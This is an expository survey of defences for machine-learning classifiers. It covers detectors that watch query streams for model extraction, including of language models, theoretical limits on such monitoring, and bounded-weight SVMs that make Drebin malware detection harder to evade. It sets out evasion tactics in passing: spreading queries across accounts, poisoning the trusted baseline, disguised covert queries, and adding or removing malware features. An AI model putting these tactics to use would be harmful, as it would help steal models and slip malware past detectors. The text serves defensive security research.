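The detector in *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one from the same customer. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers, but systematically generated queries disturb it. For example, shifting each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1, as Papernot and colleagues did with handwritten digits, produces a new image at a Euclidean distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the old one. Thousands of such queries put a spike in the curve at 2.8. Juuti and colleagues report that PRADA detected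 every earlier extraction attack with no false alarms.

For decision trees, *Fraternal Twins* (2017) borrows an idea from digital watermarking and measures the share of a customer's queries that fall close to the tree's boundaries. An attacker can lower this share by mixing in harmless cover queries. Even with 40 cover queries for each real one, an attacker who didn't know the training data failed to extract the whole tree, partly because they couldn't tell which queries were harmless. An attacker who knew some of the data was more successful.

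### False alarms and attackers with real data

Even a good detector can flag mostly honest customers if attackers are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest customers, and one customer in 1,000 is an attacker. Among 100,000 customers, it will flag 90 attackers and 999 honest customers. The company would lose business if it closed all these accounts, so someone has to investigate them. A detector with a high area under the curve can still have this problem, because the area doesn't measure how many false alarms the company must accept to catch most attackers.

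A bigger problem is that attackers can use natural inputs. One well-known attack, KnockoffNets, sends the target ordinary photographs from some other collection and trains a copy on the answers. *D-ADD* tested PRADA on this attack, for example by querying a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs from CIFAR-100. PRADA could not distinguish these queries from ordinary ones, and it also missed attacks that use artificially generated images. An attacker whose inputs come from the same source as the customers' would be even harder to detect. *MISLEADER* (2025) therefore argues that defences shouldn't assume that an attacker's queries look unusual.

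Monitoring can still be worthwhile, because not every attacker has realistic data. According to *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), published extraction attacks succeed mostly because the attacker has access to such data, and researchers have greatly overestimated how much the queries contribute. A detector that blocks artificial queries would then stop attackers with little data of their own, who gain the most from a copy. Attackers with enough realistic data to get past the detector could have done part of the work without the target, though they would still have had to pay for labels.

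### A theorem about watching queries

An attacker who sends only ordinary inputs and records the answers looks exactly like a customer. By Vorobeychik and Li's theorem, this attacker gets a good copy whenever the type of classifier is efficiently learnable from examples, so monitoring can't guarantee protection in that case. It might still help with classifiers that nobody can learn efficiently from ordinary examples, because the attacker then has to choose special queries, which monitoring might detect.

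Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) shows that monitoring can fail there too. The result covers efficient defences that decide whether to cut off a client by analysing the distribution of the client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops dishonest clients before they reverse engineer the model. Karchmer proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no such defence for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees can be sound while satisfying a basic form of completeness.

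The assumption concerns a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. You get many random strings, and for each you are told whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some of these answers are wrong. Without the errors, you could find the secret by solving linear equations. With the errors, the problem seems to be extremely hard, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on its difficulty. Karchmer needs a strong form of the assumption, which says that even algorithms allowed somewhat less than exponential time can't solve the problem.

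The proof builds on Covert Learning, which Canetti and Karchmer (2021) developed for someone who must send queries through an untrusted intermediary. Roughly, the attacker disguises each informative query so that it looks like ordinary random traffic to anyone who can't solve the parity problem. The attacker holds the secret, so they can still use the answers. They also choose all the queries in advance, so the defender can't look for queries that react to earlier answers.

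The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a detector may still catch real attackers who are careless or lack suitable data. The theorem also depends on what ordinary traffic looks like. Karchmer extends the covert attack to a wider range of traffic in which the features vary independently, but only for classifiers that depend on very few of them. The words in real emails don't vary independently. The theorem applies to defences that only monitor queries, so a company can still limit the number of queries or change the answers.

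### Monitoring language models

The queries to a language model are texts, and a single question from an attacker usually looks like anyone else's. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore judge a whole window of 1,500 queries at once. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The detector then uses a kernel $k$ to compare the window with a batch of past queries that the company trusts:

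$$\text{average } k(x, x') + \text{average } k(y, y') - 2 \times \text{average } k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are different queries from the trusted batch, and $y$ and $y'$ are different queries from the new window. If the batch and the window come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the two as within each, and the total is close to zero. The company sets the alarm threshold by comparing trusted batches with each other.

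Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries. They also adapted PRADA and SEAT (an older detector that looks for pairs of similar queries) to work on the same windows. The table shows the share of windows each detector flagged, depending on how much of the traffic came from an attacker.

| Detector | No attack (false alarms) | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
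|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

In its original form, PRADA did no better than a coin toss on text. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

The new detector needs a trusted batch of clean traffic for comparison. When attack queries made up 5% of that batch, it flagged 62.7% of benign windows. An attacker might be able to contaminate the batch by sending queries slowly for months before the company collects it.

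Liu, Guo and Dong also tested one attack, on a classifier of film reviews, with attackers who knew about the detector and chose queries that resembled ordinary traffic. When 5% of the queries in a window came from the attacker, the better of two such strategies lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copy's agreement with the target from 78% to 70%. When the attacker's share was 10% or more, the detector still flagged every such window. They acknowledge that stronger attackers could do better, for example by paraphrasing their queries or selecting them from a larger pool.

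A detector that needs 1,500 queries at a time has serious difficulty when an attacker splits queries among accounts. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the average account sent only about 1,150 queries in six weeks, so a detector that watched each account separately would not have filled one window for a typical account. The company could pool accounts, but honest traffic would then dilute the attack. The campaign's queries, about 640,000 a day, would be 0.6% of the traffic on a service that handled 100 million a day, far below the level at which the detector starts to miss attacks. Pooling works much better if the company can first group accounts that seem to belong together, for instance by how they pay or when they are active.

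### A benchmark of both kinds of defence

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared ten defences under the same conditions, including the three detectors above. Each attacker sent 1,000 queries to a language model and trained a smaller model on the answers. One attack, QEDKS, writes its own queries from templates and asks follow-up questions. The new detector and SEAT each flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries, and PRADA flagged none. A simpler attack, SeqKD, takes its queries from a fixed pool, mostly questions that people had asked chatbots. The new detector flagged none of the 20 SeqKD batches, and SEAT and PRADA flagged one each.

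The batches contained only 50 queries, which may partly explain the misses. The false alarm rates in this test also mean little, because there were only four batches of ordinary queries, and PRADA's 25% rate came from a single batch. Still, the detectors missed the attack that was easiest to carry out.

Three of the defences alter the classifier's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested each defence against three attacks. The copy became less accurate in seven of the nine combinations and slightly more accurate in the other two. The largest drop was 3.5 percentage points, for the ADS defence against the QEDKS attack, and no other drop exceeded 1.1 points. The attackers did nothing to counter the defences, so these results probably overstate how well the defences work.

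The benchmark included attackers who rewrote the answers before training on them, but only for three defences that hide statistical marks in the text so that the owner can later show that someone trained a model on it. The attackers paraphrased the answers or translated them into French and back. Translation made the copies 5 to 11 percentage points less accurate. The attackers also had little reason to rewrite the answers, because in these tests none of the marks left convincing evidence in copies trained on the unaltered text.

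## Limiting the weights of a support vector machine that may be copied

Random weights, noisy answers and query monitoring are meant to stop an attacker from getting an accurate copy of the classifier. A defender can instead assume that the attacker already has one, and train the classifier so that evading it still takes many changes to the input. Demontis, Melis and colleagues did this for Drebin, an Android malware detector, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). Drebin can run on the phone, so an attacker may be able to read its weights without sending any queries.

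### Drebin with bounded weights

Drebin examines an app without running it. It collects strings from the app's manifest, which lists the permissions and hardware the app requests, and from the compiled code, which contains network addresses and calls to system functions. Each string is a Boolean feature, equal to 1 if the app contains it, and a linear SVM classifies the app from these features.

Attackers can usually add features safely, for example by requesting a permission that the app never uses. Removing features is harder, because the malware may need them to work.

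Demontis and colleagues keep the usual SVM objective and add a lower and an upper limit on every weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\, w \cdot w + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_k^{\text{lb}} \leq w_k \leq w_k^{\text{ub}}$$

Suppose a malicious app has three features and a score of 3, and $b = 0$. If the weights are $(3, 0, 0)$, the attacker can reach the boundary by removing only the first feature. If they are $(1, 1, 1)$, the attacker has to remove all three. In general, if no weight exceeds $M$ in absolute value, each change lowers the score by at most $M$, so an app with score $s$ needs at least $s/M$ changes.

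Limiting the weights works because training still tries to give malicious examples a score of at least 1 and legitimate ones a score of at most $-1$. If no weight is larger than 0.5 in absolute value, two apps on opposite sides of this gap must differ in at least four features. Dividing all the weights by ten would not help, because it would also divide the scores by ten.

Limiting the weights can reduce accuracy if a few features carry most of the useful information. It also takes more memory, since an SVM that relies on many features can't have mostly zero weights.

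### Why the largest weight matters

A theorem about SVM training explains which penalty on the weights suits which kind of attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an opponent who may shift the training examples by amounts $\delta_i$, with a total budget of $c$. They prove that training against the worst such shifts is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights:

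$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \leq c}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

Here $\|w\|_*$ is the most that a shift of size 1 can change the score. In the proof, shifting an example by $\delta_i$ raises its loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so the whole budget can add at most $c\,\|w\|_*$. The opponent can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. Such an example always exists because the theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly.

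The penalty depends on how the opponent's budget measures a shift:

| Size of a shift | Matching penalty | Penalty for $(3, 0, 0)$ | Penalty for $(1, 1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all features | Largest weight | 3 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | Euclidean length of $w$ | 3 | 1.73 |
| Largest change to any one feature | Sum of the weights | 3 | 3 |

An ordinary SVM penalises the Euclidean length of its weight vector, which gives it some protection against small changes spread over many features. Malware authors would rather change a few features completely, and the corresponding protection against that is a penalty on the largest absolute weight. Demontis and colleagues' limits on the weights have nearly the same effect as adding this penalty to the usual one.

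The theorem doesn't show how many changes to each app the classifier can withstand. Its budget for changes is shared across the whole training set, whereas a real attacker can make several changes to every malicious app. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because a separate one for each example tends to make the classifier too cautious.

In *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) tested whether matching the penalty to the attack makes an SVM harder to evade, using handwritten 8s and 9s. An SVM with a penalty on its largest weight was much harder to evade than an ordinary SVM when the attacker changed a few pixels a lot, but easier to evade when the attacker changed many pixels slightly. In one example, the attacker wanted a 9 to pass as an 8, which required a negative score. Changing a few pixels a lot gave a score of $-0.22$ on the ordinary SVM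 and $0.11$ on the penalized one. Changing many pixels slightly gave $0.21$ on the ordinary SVM and $-0.16$ on the penalized one.

### How many changes it took to evade Drebin

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 legitimate apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, they trained the detectors on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, set aside another 30,000 for the attacker, and tested on the rest. Of more than a million features, they kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and legitimate apps. All detection rates below are at a threshold that blocks 1% of legitimate apps.

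One experiment compared the bounded SVM with an ordinary one and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random part of the data and half of the features. Averaging is an older way to spread the weights more evenly. The averaged SVM detected the most unaltered malware, just over 96%. The other two detected slightly less, so the bounded SVM lost little accuracy on malware that hadn't been altered.

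The weakest attacker knew nothing about the detector and ran the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises an app's code. Detection never fell below 90%, because DexGuard leaves the manifest and many system calls readable. Some of the malware in this test was also in the collection used for training, which may have raised the detection rate.

The other attackers chose which features to change, and the experiment altered the feature lists directly instead of building working apps. One attacker, who knew only the features and had a separate collection of apps, changed the features that best distinguished malware from legitimate apps. This was less effective than the attacks that used more knowledge, but after many changes the malware's features looked almost the same as those of legitimate apps, so no choice of weights could separate the two.

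An attacker who also knew the learning algorithm could train a surrogate, and the strongest attacker had the exact weights. Against both, the bounded SVM's detection rate fell more slowly than the others'. An attacker with the exact weights could cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to do the same to the bounded SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, about 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in the bounded one.

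Cross-validation produced a tighter limit for weights that indicate a legitimate app than for those that indicate malware, so adding legitimate-looking features achieved less. The attack on the bounded SVM therefore mostly removed features instead, which is harder to do without breaking the malware.

Fifteen changes is still a small number when there are 10,000 features. Demontis and colleagues call their results against the two best-informed attackers unsatisfying. They suggest retraining often and varying the training data so that attackers know less about the current model, which makes the defense rely partly on secrecy again.

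### Kernel machines

A kernel SVM has no separate weight for each feature, so a designer can't set limits in the same way. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, argue that the choice of kernel matters most here. Russu's thesis recommends the Gaussian kernel against small changes to many features, and the Laplacian kernel against large changes to a few:

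$$k(x, x') = \exp\Big(-\gamma \sum_j |x_j - x'_j|\Big)$$

The two kernels are identical on Boolean features, where a difference of 1 equals its own square, so the choice between them does not affect a detector like Drebin.

Suppose an attacker's changes to a file add up to $d$. With the Laplacian kernel, these changes can multiply the file's similarity to any support vector by a factor between $e^{-\gamma d}$ and $e^{\gamma d}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, ten changes can remove up to 63% of a malicious support vector's influence, but if $\gamma$ is 0.01, they can remove less than 10%. Russu therefore recommends a smaller $\gamma$. This may not help, because retraining with a smaller $\gamma$ also changes the coefficients and may make them larger. Russu's bound on the total fall in the score uses only the lower limit, $e^{-\gamma d}$, so it can be too small when the attacker moves a file towards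 legitimate support vectors.

Russu also suggests a lower penalty $C$ for margin violations by malicious examples, which caps their coefficients and can make the boundary fit more closely around the legitimate files. In a test on PDF malware, this detected more of the altered files than a plain Laplacian SVM and did better than using a different $\gamma$ for each class. The results appear only as graphs. Every version used the Laplacian kernel, so the test doesn't show how much the kernel matters. Russu chose the settings by simulating attacks and acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation, although the aim was for secure training to take no more computation than ordinary training.

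### Does a less smooth kernel move the boundary?

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, seem to support the opposite advice. They attacked Gaussian SVMs by following the gradient of the score, and found that a larger $\gamma$, which makes the kernel less smooth, often stopped the attack. For SVMs that distinguish handwritten 3s from 4s, raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.125 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 15% for altered 3s and 12% for altered 4s, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at 99.5%.

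A larger $\gamma$ flattens the score in the gaps between support vectors, where the attack can go in the wrong direction or stall, as it did against some of the PDF detectors. A flatter score doesn't mean the boundary is farther away.

Han and Rubinstein's second attack suggests that the Gaussian SVMs that had seemed robust are not. They tried it on SVMs that compute a score for each of the ten digits and choose the digit with the highest. The ordinary gradient attack can lower the two highest scores together without changing their order, so the new attack lowers the ratio between them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. The brightness changes added up to about 18 per image on average, where 1 is the difference between black and white. The same attack on linear SVMs needed changes of 19 to 21, so the Gaussian SVMs were slightly easier to evade.

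In this case, the larger $\gamma$ mainly weakened the gradient attack. On another collection of digits, the second attack succeeded only 71% of the time, up from 38%, so some of the resistance there may be real. The ratio attack can't show whether a spam filter or malware detector is resistant, because with two classes one score is always the negative of the other and their ratio never changes. A designer would have to use several kinds of attack to measure the smallest change that flips the label. Without that measurement, a low success rate for gradient attacks is weak evidence that a detector is secure.

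When Han and Rubinstein used one Gaussian SVM as a surrogate to design attacks on another trained on different images, 65% to 72% of the attacks succeeded.

### Extraction is no harder

None of these methods makes a classifier harder to extract. If a bounded SVM with 10,000 features returns its exact scores, an attacker can still solve for its parameters with 10,001 queries. Changing the kernel's smoothness or the penalty for errors doesn't stop an attacker from training a surrogate on the classifier's outputs.

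Limits on the weights could make extraction easier. Demontis and colleagues note that tight limits push many weights to exactly the upper or lower limit. If every weight were at one of two known values, an attacker would need only one bit per weight, compared with ten bits to measure an unrestricted weight to that precision. A defender who wants to protect the model itself has to add another defence, such as drawing the weights at random.

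### Newer Android tests

Demontis and colleagues split their apps at random, so the detector could train on apps newer than some of those in the test. Later researchers also test how well detectors work as apps change over time. The ELSA-RAMD benchmark, which *DeepTrust* (2025) uses, has separate tracks for altered features, altered apps and data that change over time. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses 224,965 apps from four years of Google Play. In its data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year, and a detector with a fixed list of features ignores them. Many of the new strings must be rare, though, because a list of 10,000 features covers about the same share of a typical app's strings in both periods (28% and 27%).

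Later evidence on how bounded weights affect performance is also less favourable than the evidence from 2017. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) built its own version of the secure SVM, which did worse than the ordinary one on unaltered apps. The paper attributes this partly to the defence and partly to poorer convergence during training. It also attacked both SVMs by altering real apps, and Herzog and colleagues report that the method produced an evasive version of every malicious app.

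Attackers can often evade detection even without the weights. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 78.8% against seven Android detectors, including the secure SVM, for an attacker who sees only the target's labels. The average doesn't show the success rate against the secure SVM alone. Their preferred defence is adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data. It reduced the success rate of two attacks with full knowledge to below 17%, but it protected less well when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the defender had not trained against.

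Herzog and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, that adding features can never lower an app's malware score. A linear SVM would guarantee this if the lower limit on every weight were zero. Demontis and colleagues tried lower limits of $-1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.1$, but not zero. A limit of zero would stop the detector from counting any feature as evidence that an app is legitimate, and an earlier detector with this kind of guarantee lost about 13% of its detection rate.

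Herzog and colleagues avoid most of this loss with a neural network that keeps the strongest evidence of each kind instead of adding all the evidence up. None of the five types of attack they tried evaded the network, and it detected unaltered malware about as well as the best existing detectors. But the guarantee covers only added features, so an attacker who can remove or disguise features, as in the strongest attack on the bounded SVM, may still evade detection.
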